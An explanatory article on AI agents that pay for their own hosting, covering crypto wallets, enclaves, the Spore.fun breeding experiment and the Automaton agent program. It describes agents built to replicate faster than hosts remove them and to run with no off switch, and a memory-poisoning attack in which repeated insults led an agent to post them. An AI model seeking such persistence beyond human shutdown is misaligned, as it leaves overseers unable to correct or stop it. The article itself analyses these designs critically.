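# Self-funding AI agents that pay for their own hosting

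## What is a self-funding agent?

A self-funding agent is an AI program that pays its running costs from money it has earned or raised, with no person topping up its account. For example, an agent might run on a rented server and answer questions for a small fee, which customers pay into a digital wallet that the program controls. It takes in 6 dollars a day and spends 8, with 3 going to the server and 5 to the language model that writes its answers. If the wallet starts with 60 dollars, the program can cover the daily loss of 2 dollars for thirty days. After that it can't pay the server bill, so the hosting company switches off the server and the program stops.

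Everything the wallet controls is the agent's treasury. The 8 dollars a day are its operating cost, and the thirty days are its runway, which is how long the treasury would last at the current rate of net spending. The company that provides the server is its host.

An agent that stops because it cannot pay for hosting may be able to start again. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes such an agent as bankrupt rather than dead. It freezes when it cannot pay and resumes when anyone sends money to its wallet, even decades later. This works only if a copy of its code and memory survives after payments stop. Data on a public blockchain may well survive, but the disk of an ordinary rented server usually does not.

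### Wallets, tokens and rented machines

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that describes the current situation to the model, carries out the action named in its reply (such as opening a web page, running code or sending a payment), and feeds the result back for the next step. Each step costs money because it uses the model again.

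*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that banks ask for a passport or a company registration, and software has neither. A program can pay with cryptocurrency instead, because that requires only a private key, a long secret number that the program can generate in an instant. Software called a wallet stores the key and uses it to sign payments from the key's address. Anyone who has the key can spend the money. The payments are recorded on a blockchain, which *Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) defines as a record of transactions that many computers maintain together without a central authority. These computers check that each signature is valid, regardless of whether a person or a program produced it. Many blockchains also store smart contracts, small programs that hold and move money by fixed rules.

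The size of a payment also matters. Xu puts the minimum fee of a conventional payment processor at about 30 cents plus a percentage, which rules out paying a tenth of a cent for one use of a model. Some blockchain systems settle payments for a fee of less than a cent.

Anyone with full access to a machine can usually read the keys stored on it. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that hides code and keys even from the machine's operator. An attestation is a certificate, backed by the chip maker's signature, that lets outsiders check that a particular program is running inside a genuine enclave.

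The agent's wallet usually holds either stablecoins or memecoins. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep the value of a currency, most often one US dollar, so it suits an agent with bills to pay. Its issuer can freeze it, which Hu and Fangting count among the few ways to contain an agent that has no off switch. A memecoin is a token that carries no claim on any income, and its price depends on attention and speculation. An agent can create a memecoin in minutes and keep part of the supply.

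The value of such a holding is easy to overstate. Suppose an agent issues 100 million tokens and the last trade was at one cent. The token's fully diluted valuation, its price multiplied by its total supply, is then 1 million dollars. The token trades in a liquidity pool, where a program holds reserves of two tokens and anyone can swap one for the other at a price set by a formula. Suppose this pool holds 1 million of the agent's tokens and 10,000 dollars in stablecoins, and uses a common formula that keeps the product of the two reserves constant. If the agent sells 1 million tokens, worth 10,000 dollars at the last price, the token reserve doubles, so the dollar reserve must halve, and the agent receives 5,000 dollars before fees. This sale of one per cent of the supply lowers the price to a quarter of a cent and the fully diluted valuation to 250,000 dollars.

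The last part is the machine that runs the agent. Large cloud companies generally ask for an account and a payment card in somebody's name. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes an alternative called decentralized physical infrastructure networks, or DePIN. These are marketplaces, such as io.net and Render Network, where anyone from a data-centre operator to a hobbyist can lease out spare computing capacity for cryptocurrency. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), even a smart contract can buy computation this way, without an account or an intermediary company. An agent with a wallet can therefore, at least in principle, rent the computer it runs on.

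### Money, solvency and ownership

An agent can hold money even if it doesn't cover its costs and somebody owns it. Discussions of these agents tend to conflate holding money, covering costs and having no owner.

The enclave agent tee_hee_he, a forerunner from October 2024, is a clean case. Its makers, from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain group Teleport/Flashbots, had it generate its wallet key and its password for the social network X inside an enclave, so that they could neither spend its money nor post in its name. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* presents this as proof that no human was pulling the strings. Yet the design included no source of income. The agent ran on a single machine that its makers could unplug, and after seven days the software released the account's credentials to them. It had exclusive control of a wallet, and it depended on its makers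 for everything else. (Many agents of that season had less: Nous Research notes that the creator of the chatbot Truth Terminal held its keys as well.)

An agent that covers its own costs can also have an owner. Hu and Fangting imagine a satisfied owner who says of his agent, "It pays its own inference and sends me the surplus every Friday." Inference means running the model. This owner keeps a set of keys that override the agent's, chooses its goal and collects the profit. The agent is fully self-funding, and it is his property much as a vending machine would be.

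Hu and Fangting say an agent becomes ownerless when its owner dies or loses the keys, or when the organisation behind it falls apart. The blockchain doesn't record this change, and payments from the agent's wallet continue as before, but nobody monitors them. An ownerless agent may still be insolvent or depend on donations from strangers, so lacking an owner doesn't show that it has a working business.

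If no human can read an agent's key, only the agent can move its money, but that doesn't determine who is legally responsible for the result. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a chapter on payments between software agents, treats the legal principal throughout as a person or institution that delegates only day-to-day actions to software. Xu is far more enthusiastic about independent agents but concedes that even one wrapped in a shell company depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

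### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most careful scale so far for how independent an agent is. It describes four levels on the way to a self-sovereign agent, an AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and spending resources without ongoing human involvement.

At level 1, the agent can browse, write code and use online services, possibly for days, but a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment. The sponsor can easily stop the agent by ending the process or revoking the passwords.

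At Level 2, the agent also controls its own funds, buys its own services and expects to take in at least as much as it spends. A sponsor can no longer stop it by withdrawing support, but its host still can. The agent runs on one particular machine, or behind one account that requires a person's identity, and whoever shuts down that machine or account disables the agent, however much money it has. The question-answering program with its 6 dollars a day falls short of Level 2 because it spends more than it takes in and draws on its savings.

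An agent reaches level 3 when it can set up copies of itself on new machines and hand over its keys, instructions and memory without help. Any single server then becomes expendable. What persists is a line of copies, and Qu and colleagues express the condition for its survival as a race:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ is the rate at which working copies come online and $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ is the rate at which other parties remove them. If hosts shut down two copies a week and the survivors set up three, the number of copies grows. The inequality doesn't account for copies failing together, which can happen when they all buy their answers from one model provider or all spend from one wallet. Slower changes can also wipe out all the copies, because if a platform rewrites its rules or a trick stops being profitable, every copy repeats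 the same obsolete behaviour.

Level 4 is meant to deal with that. The agent monitors its earnings and failures, proposes changes to its strategy, tools or code, tests and installs them, and reverses any that make things worse. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch-and-detach" because the agent's operation no longer depends on what the developer does or intends. They name no single point at which such an agent can be stopped, but their list of unsolved problems includes several ways it might stop working on its own. Small errors build up over long tasks, and attempts at self-improvement can break things that used to work. They assume that even at this level the top-level goal, such as continuing to earn, stays as the developer wrote it.

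As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent at the top of the scale. They class Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents bred successors, as partial attempts that rely on a single source of income, usually a memecoin. They still call fully self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility because wallets, computing priced in cryptocurrency and automated deployment already exist. The existence of these tools doesn't show that an agent can earn enough to keep them running, and Qu and colleagues admit that the evidence for this is thin.

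The levels also don't always build on one another. Computer viruses were spreading by copying themselves long before any program had a wallet, and they can persist without breaking even because they use other people's machines without paying. A self-funding agent differs in that it pays its host, which gives the host a reason to keep it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the language models now used to build such agents. In July 2011 a user called julz suggested on a Bitcoin forum that a program with its own wallet could sell services and buy hosting, processing and memory, and that even a fairly stupid one might survive for a while. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell answered with a worked example, a file store named StorJ. Users would pay it for each day of storage and each download, and it would delete any file whose balance stayed negative for too long. It would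 not be intelligent enough to find new hosts itself, so it would pay people for scripts that told it how to move. *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016) quotes both posts and draws four criteria from them: the agent earns what it needs to keep running, including its server space, it adapts, it can replicate, and it deals with people as a peer. Three of these criteria reappear, stated more formally, in Qu and colleagues' scale ten years later.

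Their own proposal, a Berlin art project called terra0, applied the criteria to a forest. The founders would buy a piece of land and sign it over to a smart contract in exchange for tokens representing the contract's debt to them. The contract would sell licences to fell trees. Every six months, a program would use satellite pictures to work out how much timber could be felled without shrinking the forest. The contract would use the proceeds to buy back the tokens. Once the founders held none, the forest would be its own sole shareholder and could save its income to buy more land.

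Weird Economies' *the development of terra0* explains why the project's first test site, a tenth of a hectare east of Berlin with about a hundred conifers, could not pay for itself. Even one satellite survey a year would have cost more than the timber could bring in, and no buyer wanted so little wood. Nor did terra0 legally own the land. In 2018 the group turned to a bonsai in a gallery. Its smart contract used visitors' donations to pay the hosting institution a little cryptocurrency whenever the tree needed water or trimming. The bonsai could be described as funding itself or as having many patrons, where a patron is anyone who covers an agent's costs, whether openly or through unpaid work.

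Unpaid work is harder to spot. *Gaka-chu* (Castelló Ferrer, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm that painted Japanese characters and auctioned the canvases through a smart contract. Between March and September 2021, the robot sold four paintings, ordered new supplies and repaid the investors who had lent it money to start. A human assistant shipped the paintings and set out each new canvas, brush and pot of paint. The wallet's expenses don't include the assistant's time or the industrial arm.

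Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution by building software that reproduces and mutates, also became interested in blockchains. Their classic simulations, Tierra and Avida, produced a burst of novelty and then stalled, which Hu and Rong attribute to the digital organisms' closed worlds. A public blockchain is open to strangers and their money. It is also very hard to switch off. Hu and Fangting note that halting a single smart contract, The DAO, in 2016 took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network. In *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024) built a contract designed to pay for its own copies, though they had tried it only on a test network.

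Smart contracts have far too little computing capacity to run a language model. Enclaves and rentable computing provided enough, and token-holding agents multiplied in the last months of 2024. In October, Truth Terminal became what some consider the first AI millionaire through a memecoin inspired by its posts, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. When tee_hee_he went online on 29 October, a stranger issued a memecoin about it within ninety minutes, according to the timeline in Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. An open-source toolkit, ElizaOS, made it simple to give an agent a wallet, a memory and a social-media account, and Hu and Rong count thousands of agents on the sites that list them. Most of the new agents had a token and an audience, whereas the forest, the file store and the painting robot all had a product to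 sell. Spore.fun, which opened on 25 December 2024, required its agents to fund themselves through their tokens and audiences.

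## What happened to the agents of Spore.fun?

Spore.fun was an attempt to breed self-funding agents. Marvin Tong and his team built it at the end of 2024. Tong founded Phala, which rents out servers with enclaves. The team set up one agent, which issued a memecoin called SPORE, and thirteen descendants followed. All thirteen had stopped running by 18 May 2025, and the original agent stopped posting in January 2026. The fullest account is a case study by Hu and Rong in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Artificial Life. They wanted to know whether contact with real markets and people would keep digital organisms evolving.

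### The rules

Tong (2024) argued in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* that an AI designed only by humans inherits human limits. He concluded that later agents should come from earlier ones, and that success in a market should decide which survive. He hoped this would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but warned readers not to invest lightly. The crypto writer 0xjs lists the project's rules, which the team called the Spore Ten Commandments. Under the first four, only an AI may create an AI, each AI must create its own wealth, only successful AIs may reproduce, and those that fail must destroy themselves.

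A new agent began as a copy of ElizaOS running in one of Phala's enclaves. It generated its wallet keys and X password there, then issued a token on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a memecoin on the Solana blockchain. According to 0xjs, it bought 10.1 per cent of the supply at launch, kept 10 per cent and sent 0.1 per cent to ai16z, a crypto group whose founder also created ElizaOS. It then posted memes, price news and replies on X to attract buyers. Its treasury was meant to pay the enclave's rent.

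Once its token's fully diluted valuation reached $500,000, an agent could reproduce, and the token moved to a liquidity pool on Raydium, a Solana exchange. An agent that did not reach that valuation by a deadline had to destroy itself and leave its remaining money to a common treasury. Hu and Rong give fourteen days as an example of the deadline.

To reproduce, the parent sold some of its tokens for 10 SOL, Solana's currency. A software routine then created a wallet and a token for the child and gave it a copy of the parent's settings file, which served as its genome. Random changes to the file could alter, for example, how often the child posted or the style of its prompts. All the agents used the same language model, so these changes couldn't give a child a better one. The child kept 10 per cent of its new token and sent 5 per cent to its parent and 0.1 per cent to ai16z. If the child reached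 the $500,000 mark, its share would be worth $50,000 on paper and its parent's $25,000.

The target measured only the price of the token, so whether an agent reproduced or died would have depended on its token's popularity, regardless of whether it had paying customers. The rules therefore tested whether an agent could attract speculators, and they tested solvency only by requiring it to pay rent.

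People also had more influence than the first commandment suggests. Buyers set the price that determined which agents could reproduce. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of the parent's token could vote on proposals for the character and purpose of its children.

### Five generations in five months

Hu and Rong collected 17,232 posts that the original agent published between January and April 2025, an average of more than 140 a day. They count 946 original posts and 16,268 replies to other accounts, which leaves 18 posts unaccounted for. They also traced token launches, prices and transactions on Solana, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. All the collected posts come from the one agent that lasted, so they can't be used to tell whether it behaved differently from those that failed.

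The original agent was the first generation, and its children, Adam and Eve, were the second. Hu and Rong, citing a family tree on a fan wiki, report six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth.

The number of agents in the third generation doesn't quite fit the published rules. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, each successful parent has two children, which would allow at most four agents in that generation. Six days into the experiment, 0xjs counted four in preparation, so two more must have followed. Either a parent reproduced more than once or the developers changed the rule.

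The starting date is also uncertain. Hu and Rong say the project opened on 25 December 2024 and the first token followed a day later. But Solana Compass' *Spore* (2026), an entry in a directory of Solana projects, cites an announcement by Tong on 24 December that holders of SPORE were receiving free Adam and Eve tokens. SPORE must have existed by then, so Hu and Rong's dates are probably a few days late.

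The agents launched during a market boom. On 27 December, Amaral (2024) reported more than 37,000 SPORE transactions a day in *3 New Cryptos Launched This Week to Keep an Eye On*. According to 0xjs, the total value of SPORE tokens was 40 million dollars after six days, eighty times the threshold for reproduction. One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that large sums flowed into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed. The two agents had done so little by then that those buyers can hardly have been judging their behaviour.

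Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced an agent's prospects more than anything in its settings file. This makes the family tree hard to interpret. Memecoin prices fell sharply in the following months, and a threshold that was easy to reach in December became difficult. The drop from six agents to four and then to one may reflect only the falling market. Comparing the agents' tokens with ordinary memecoins launched on the same days would help separate the market's effect from the agents' own, but the case study doesn't do this.

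The thirteen deaths are similarly hard to interpret because Hu and Rong don't sort them by cause. The deadline could explain the deaths of agents whose tokens never reached $500,000, but not those of agents that had children, because they had already passed that test. At least one of Adam and Eve must have passed it, as must at least one agent in each of the next two generations. These parents may instead have run out of rent money or broken down, or the developers may have used the kill switch, which could end any agent at will.

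### Snipers

Each birth began with a parent sending money to a new wallet, and anyone can watch a wallet on a public blockchain. Bots that the developers called snipers watched the parents' wallets. When a child's token appeared, the bots bought it in the same block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together.

Being first is valuable because Pump.fun sells new tokens along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with every purchase. Suppose a launch follows the constant-product formula from the previous section and starts with 1 billion tokens, priced as if the other reserve held 5,000 dollars. A sniper spends 5,000 dollars and gets 500 million tokens. Ordinary buyers then spend another 5,000 dollars and get only 167 million. If the sniper now sells everything, it receives 9,000 dollars, and the price drops by 84 per cent. The ordinary buyers could then sell all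 their tokens for only 1,000 dollars. The sniper has gained the 4,000 dollars that the ordinary buyers lost, and the new agent has a collapsed token and angry holders.

Hu and Rong write that "Generation 1 was wiped out in this manner." This can't be literally true, because the first generation was the original agent, which survived. "Generation" here probably means a version of the launch method. ChainCatcher's *Phala Network founder* (2024) reports that Tong announced a "fourth-generation token issuance model" on 31 December, when the fourth generation of agents probably didn't exist yet. If this reading is correct, the team replaced its first three launch methods in little more than a week.

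The second method was a patch that the developers wrote in a hurry. A parent spread its money over seven candidate tokens and then adopted the one that snipers had disturbed least. Neither the bots nor ordinary buyers could know in advance which token it would adopt, and anyone who had bought one of the other six was left with a token that had no agent. Users complained of a "pre-announced rug", a reference to the rug pull, a scam in which a token's issuer takes the buyers' money and disappears.

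The third method kept the token secret for longer. The parent created candidate tokens one after another and watched the first purchases of each. If the purchases looked too much like bot trading, it abandoned the candidate and tried again. It published the token's address only when the early buyers looked like people.

Hu and Rong describe the contest as an arms race between predators and prey, and compare it with Tierra, the artificial-life simulation in which parasites evolved. The comparison does not hold for the new defences, which in Tierra arose from mutations in the organisms. At Spore.fun, people noticed the attack and wrote new code, and no agent's settings file mutated into a safer way of launching a token. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the patches were crucial for the survival of later generations, and ask whether agents that need such help are evolving in the wild or in a "digital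 terrarium".

The patches were also a subsidy. Somebody at the project diagnosed the attack and wrote and installed two rounds of countermeasures, and none of the published accounts mentions an agent paying for that work. The developers supported the agents much as the assistant who set out the paint supported Gaka-chu. The agents held their own keys, but they depended on people to repair their way of raising money when it failed.

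### Memory, Adam and Eve

Each agent stored past exchanges and drew on them when writing new posts. Hu and Rong regard this memory as the only part of an agent that the outside world could change directly, and it proved easy to abuse. Trolls found that repeating an insulting phrase often enough would fill an agent's memory and lead it to post the insult itself, an attack called memory poisoning. Hu and Rong compare this to the manipulation of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users got to post offensive content within hours of its release.

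An enclave doesn't prevent this, because the insults arrived as ordinary replies on X, which the agent was supposed to read. An agent that depends on attention can't simply ignore strangers, and more than 90% of the original agent's posts were replies to other accounts. The damage here was embarrassing posts, but the same program also controlled a wallet.

Adam and Eve started from identical code, but they disagreed when a developer proposed adding "community DNA", meaning traits suggested by people, to their offspring. Adam's account posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its children, while Eve's welcomed the collaboration. Hu and Rong, who find this episode the most revealing, attribute the difference to the separate experiences stored in the two agents' memories. They add that it reflects no conscious decision, and that nobody could reproduce it exactly because language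 models are partly random.

That randomness weakens the explanation. A language model can give opposite answers to the same question even when its memory hasn't changed. Showing that memory made the difference would require asking each agent the question many times, then swapping their memories and asking again. Spore.fun provides only one answer from each of two agents. Their memories also had little time to diverge. Hu and Rong put the period at two weeks, but Tong announced Eve's new launch rules on 31 December, only a week after announcing the two tokens.

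Tong set out a policy based on the posts in a memo titled "Adam-left / Eve-right". Adam's descendants would continue to launch on Pump.fun with no protection against snipers, in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly while most died. Eve's descendants would accept proposals from people and use a system called AIPool, which capped each person's contribution.

According to ChainCatcher, approved contributors on Eve's side would get 65 per cent of a new token, in proportion to what they paid in. Another 20 per cent would go into a liquidity pool paired with SPORE, and the issuer would destroy its claim on the pool so that nobody could withdraw the reserves. The new agent would keep 10 per cent and its parent would receive 5 per cent, as under the old rules. This system left much less for snipers to buy cheaply at launch. It also tied each child to the original agent's token, because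 anyone who sold the child's token into the pool would be paid in SPORE.

Hu and Rong call the split a form of cultural speciation, and say the two lineages lasted long enough to meet a standard test for telling real evolutionary change from noise. Their own results make this hard to accept. Both lineages were extinct by 18 May 2025, less than five months after they began, and Tong, not the agents, wrote the two sets of rules, although the agents' posts prompted them.

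### Did the agents pay their rent?

Hu and Rong list self-funding among the parts of the experiment that "behaved as designed". They write in their project description that rental fees are "paid directly from the agent's token treasury", but in their results they write that each treasury "is designed to fund" the agent's computing. They don't give the price of the enclave, a hosting bill, or the date and amount of any payment. Phala's page about the project describes a "closed-loop economy" in which tokens cover computing costs, also without figures.

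Later writers have treated the agents' self-funding as established. Solana Compass says that the project produced five generations of agents that paid their own way. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun as evidence of agents that pay for their own inference "with no human able to reach in and stop them". The case study doesn't document the payments, and it reports that the developers had a kill switch, which contradicts the claim that no human could stop the agents.

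It should be possible to prove that an agent paid its rent, because Solana transactions are public. To pay from its token, an agent would have to sell some of its holdings for SOL or a stablecoin, then send money to an address belonging to Phala. These transfers would recur and match the price of a server. Proof would also require checking that the developers weren't sending similar amounts into the agent's wallet. Hu and Rong gathered transaction data for the agents, so they were well placed to look for this pattern, but neither they nor any of the other accounts cite a rent payment.

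The best-known figure in the case study is the original agent's wallet balance of $114,072.45 on 18 May 2025, which Hu and Rong took from a public dashboard. It doesn't show whether the agent paid its bills, because the balance was probably made up almost entirely of the agent's own tokens, valued at the latest price. All SPORE tokens together were worth $1.1 million that day, so the wallet held the equivalent of about 10 per cent of the supply, the share the agent kept at launch. The early figures from 0xjs show nearly the same ratio, with $4.3 million in holdings against a total of $40 million. The balance fell by 97 per cent between the two dates because the token's price fell, and would have fallen whether or not the agent paid any bills.

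The ratio can't rule out rent payments either. Because Hu and Rong round the total to 1.1 million dollars, the balance is consistent with any share between 9.9 and 10.9 per cent of the supply. One per cent of the supply was worth about 11,000 dollars at the time. The agent could have sold several thousand dollars' worth of tokens to pay for a server without any visible effect on these figures. (Turning the rest into cash would have been much harder than the balance suggests.)

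The larger problem is that Phala built the agents, rented them their servers and supplied data to the researchers. An independent host would switch off an agent that stopped paying, so the agent's survival would be some evidence that it had paid. Phala had reasons to be lenient, since its founder created the project and its page about Spore.fun ends by inviting readers to try its cloud service. It could have kept an agent running after a missed payment without outsiders being able to tell. Hu and Rong thank Tong and a colleague at Phala for sharing data. Both of their interviews were with developers of the project, and they report none with token buyers or independent hosts.

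The original agent must also have had outside help at the start. A child could draw on the 10 SOL that its parent raised, but the first agent had no parent, so someone had to supply the money to buy its first tokens. That needn't disqualify it as self-funding, because human businesses also start with outside capital. But the second commandment, that each AI must create its own wealth, can't have applied in full to this agent, which lasted longest.

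Spore.fun shows only that a program whose keys were in an enclave could issue a token and attract buyers, and that for several months it held tokens worth more on paper than a small server costs. It is still unknown whether any of the fourteen agents used that wealth to pay its host.

### The original agent after May 2025

Hu and Rong last observed the original agent on 18 May 2025. When Solana Compass checked on the project again on 18 October 2026, it appeared dormant. The agent's X account, which used to post many times a day, had posted nothing since 24 January 2026. The website still loaded, but its counters for living and breeding agents showed dashes, and a page where holders could deposit tokens listed no agents or deposits. Nobody had announced a shutdown. The Grid's registry of crypto projects still lists Spore as active, but the entry doesn't report any recent activity.

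The token had lost almost all of its value. CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* puts the peak at 8.1 cents on 1 January 2025, whereas the data site Mobula puts it at 5.3 cents five days later. At those prices, the supply of about 1 billion tokens was worth about 81 million or 53 million dollars. FX Empire's *Spore (SPORE) Profile & Statistics* lists a much lower price for 9 May, evidently in 2026. Around 27 November 2026, CoinMarketCap showed a price of 0.006 cents, 99.9 per cent below its peak.

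The table below shows the value over time of the whole supply and of the 10 per cent that the agent kept at launch. In the third column, the amounts for late December 2024 and May 2025 are the reported holdings, and the others are 10 per cent of the total value.

| Date | All SPORE tokens | The agent's tenth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | $40 million | $4.3 million | 0xjs |
| Peak, January 2025 | $53–81 million | $5.3–8.1 million | Mobula; CoinMarketCap |
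| 18 May 2025 | $1.1 million | $114,072 | Hu and Rong |
| Mid-2025 | $561,000 | $56,000 | Mobula |
| 9 May 2026 | $149,000 | $15,000 | FX Empire |
| About 27 November 2026 | $61,600 | $6,200 | CoinMarketCap |

By November 2026, trading in SPORE had almost stopped. CoinMarketCap recorded about seven cents of trading in 24 hours. Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price* recorded less than one cent and put the token's total value at just under 60,000 dollars. The token still had more than 18,000 holders. An agent that needed to sell SPORE to pay its rent would have found almost no buyers, and each sale into the liquidity pool would have pushed the price down further.

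None of this explains why the agent fell silent in January 2026. It may have run out of money, though the token's later value doesn't clearly support that. The agent started with a tenth of the token supply, and that share was still worth about 15,000 dollars on paper more than three months after the last post. If the agent hadn't already sold those tokens, it could probably have sold some to help pay for its hosting.

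X may have cut off the agent's access instead. Hu and Rong had warned that an enclave does not protect an agent from the platforms it uses. X caps accounts at 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer interface, and since April 2025 has banned accounts it considers inauthentic. The agent's 140 or so posts a day were well within the cap, but X could easily have applied its other rules to an automated account that promotes its own token. Alternatively, Phala may have stopped the server, or a software fault may have gone unrepaired because the developers had moved on.

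The agent may still be running somewhere without access to X, so its silence there doesn't prove that it has stopped. Its tokens would stay in its wallet either way. A fresh attestation from the enclave would show that it was still running, and the wallet's outgoing payments might show whether it was still paying for hosting.

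## How does an agent pay for its server and its model?

An agent with money in its wallet still needs sellers who will accept payment without a card in a person's name. Some developers let their agents pay for each request in stablecoins. Others have them buy credit in advance or rent servers from hosts that take cryptocurrency. Automaton, an agent program that Conway Research released in February 2026, uses stablecoins and prepaid credit. Conway Research expected its agents to earn this money by selling services, whereas Spore.fun's agents depended on their tokens.

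### Paying for a single request

x402 is a protocol by which a web server asks for payment in its reply and a program pays in stablecoins. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the authors of the web's HTTP standard reserved in 1997 without defining how it should work. According to Spark's *x402*, the crypto exchange Coinbase published the protocol in May 2025.

One company that sells this way is Firecrawl, which charges a cent per query for extracting content from web pages, according to *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* An agent that buys from such a seller goes through these steps, adapted from an outline by Circle, the company that issues the stablecoin USDC:

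1. The agent asks the seller's server for the content of a page.
2. The server replies with code 402. The reply states the price, the tokens and blockchains that the seller accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer one cent to that address.
4. The agent repeats its request and attaches the signed authorisation.
5. The server checks the authorisation, or passes it to a facilitator, a company that checks payments for sellers.
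6. The server sends the content, along with a confirmation of the payment.

Someone also has to carry out the transfer on the blockchain. Coinbase runs a service for this, called a facilitator, which gives sellers one command to verify a payment and another to settle it.

The signature authorizes one transfer of a stated amount, so the seller can't use it to take more, and the seller never learns the agent's key. The agent needs no account or subscription. But x402 doesn't check whether the content is any good, and there is no card company to reverse the transfer if the seller cheats. It also doesn't check who controls the wallet, so the seller can't tell whether a program is spending its own earnings or its employer's money.

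### Credit and rented enclaves

Paying separately for every request suits occasional purchases, but an agent may call its model hundreds of times a day, and its server has to stay on between payments. The second version of x402 added reusable sessions, which let a wallet that has already paid return without repeating the whole payment process. A provider can also let the agent buy credit in one larger payment, then deduct each model call and each hour of server time from the balance.

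Prepaid credit is less useful than stablecoins because an agent can spend it only with the provider that issued it, and only for as long as that provider honours it. If an agent with $50 in stablecoins buys $20 of credit, it can still spend the other $30 anywhere that accepts stablecoins. If the provider closes, the agent loses both its server and any unspent credit, leaving it less money to rent another server.

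An agent can rent an enclave, as the Spore.fun agents did from Phala. This protects the wallet's key from the host but doesn't make the rent easier to pay. The agent must also buy model calls from someone else, unless it rents a machine powerful enough to run a model.

### How Automaton works

Sigil Wen, a Canadian programmer in his early twenties, announced Automaton on 17 February 2026 in an essay about what he called Web 4.0, an internet whose users are AI agents. He argued that AI systems lack permission more than ability. According to ChainCatcher, he complained that even the most capable agents couldn't rent a server or register a domain name without involving a person.

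Christopher (2026) points out in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that Wen's contribution was to combine existing parts under one rule: the agent must earn enough to keep running. Agents already had wallets, x402 existed, and OpenClaw, a popular agent program, had made scheduled wake-ups common.

According to the instructions in Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's public code repository, a person first downloads and starts the program. The program generates a wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway's services. It then asks this person, the agent's creator, for a name, a payment address and a "genesis prompt", which is the agent's first instruction. It also registers the agent on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, so that other agents can look it up and verify its identity.

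The agent then works in the usual loop of model calls and actions. At each turn, the model receives the agent's identity, credit balance and past actions. Its possible actions include running a command on a server, putting a website online, registering a domain and sending a payment. A separate scheduled process, the heartbeat, checks the agent's health and credit even while the loop is paused.

Christopher notes that OpenClaw uses the model every time it wakes, so an agent left on overnight can run up a large bill for its owner. Automaton therefore changes its behaviour as its credit falls. With a normal balance, it uses one of the most capable models and wakes often. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops nonessential tasks. At a critical level, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income.

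An agent that is running out of money can last longer by switching to a cheaper model and waking up less often, but this may also reduce its chance of recovering. Suppose an agent has 5 dollars left, spends 5 dollars a day and earns 1. It will last a day and a quarter. If these changes cut its spending to 50 cents a day but it no longer earns anything, it will last ten days. To recover, it would have to earn more than 50 cents a day using the weaker model.

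In *Securing the Agent Economy*, Wang describes a small experiment that ran a reduced version of Automaton under a simulated shortage of funds, using a model with 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The model worked out what it needed to do but wrote its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them, so nothing happened. Wang compares this to an animal freezing under stress, but reports no comparison run without the shortage. Because a small model can make the same mistake when it has plenty of money, the choice of model may explain the failure better than the lack of funds. That would still be a problem for Automaton, which switches to a cheaper model just when the agent most needs to act.

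When the balance reaches zero, a line of code and a billing policy stop the agent's loop. People can change both, though Conway Research describes the rule as physics in its instructions and words it as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Conway Research also describes honest paid work as the agent's only path to survival, but the same instructions include a command for the creator to add money, with 5 dollars as the example, and an agent that relies on that command isn't self-funding.

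A creator can also run the program on a personal computer. The agent then pays for its model, while the creator pays for the machine and electricity. If the agent runs out of credit, its files remain on the disk and the creator can restart it, so it is only bankrupt in Hu and Fangting's sense.

A successful automaton is supposed to reproduce, though Conway Research sets no threshold comparable to Spore.fun's target token price. The automaton opens a new virtual server, sends money to a new wallet, writes a genesis prompt for its offspring agent and starts it, after which the two can exchange messages. Each offspring receives three fixed laws, which put avoiding harm above its own survival. An automaton can rewrite most of its other code while it runs, and its creator has the right to inspect every change.

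### Who keeps the accounts?

Conway Research published the code for its automaton agents, but they also need Conway Cloud, which sells them servers and model calls. According to *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned post on the website of the crypto exchange OKX, Conway's own servers forward the agents' requests to the model companies, keep the accounts, verify payments and run the virtual machines. The code for those servers is private.

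The public repository is consistent with this. It contains a client for Conway's credit system, a program that requests the balance from a server, but its list of components includes nothing that would keep the accounts. According to the instructions, automatons run on Conway Cloud. The licence allows almost any use, so a developer could legally adapt the code to use other suppliers, but would have to find or build replacements for all these services.

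An automaton needs no account in a person's name mainly because Conway has the accounts. Conway's server holds the access keys for the model companies. If one of those companies closed Conway's account, every automaton would lose that company's models, however much money it had. Conway could also refuse to serve a particular agent or change its balance. The instructions don't mention an enclave, so Conway could presumably read the private keys of any wallet stored on its machines.

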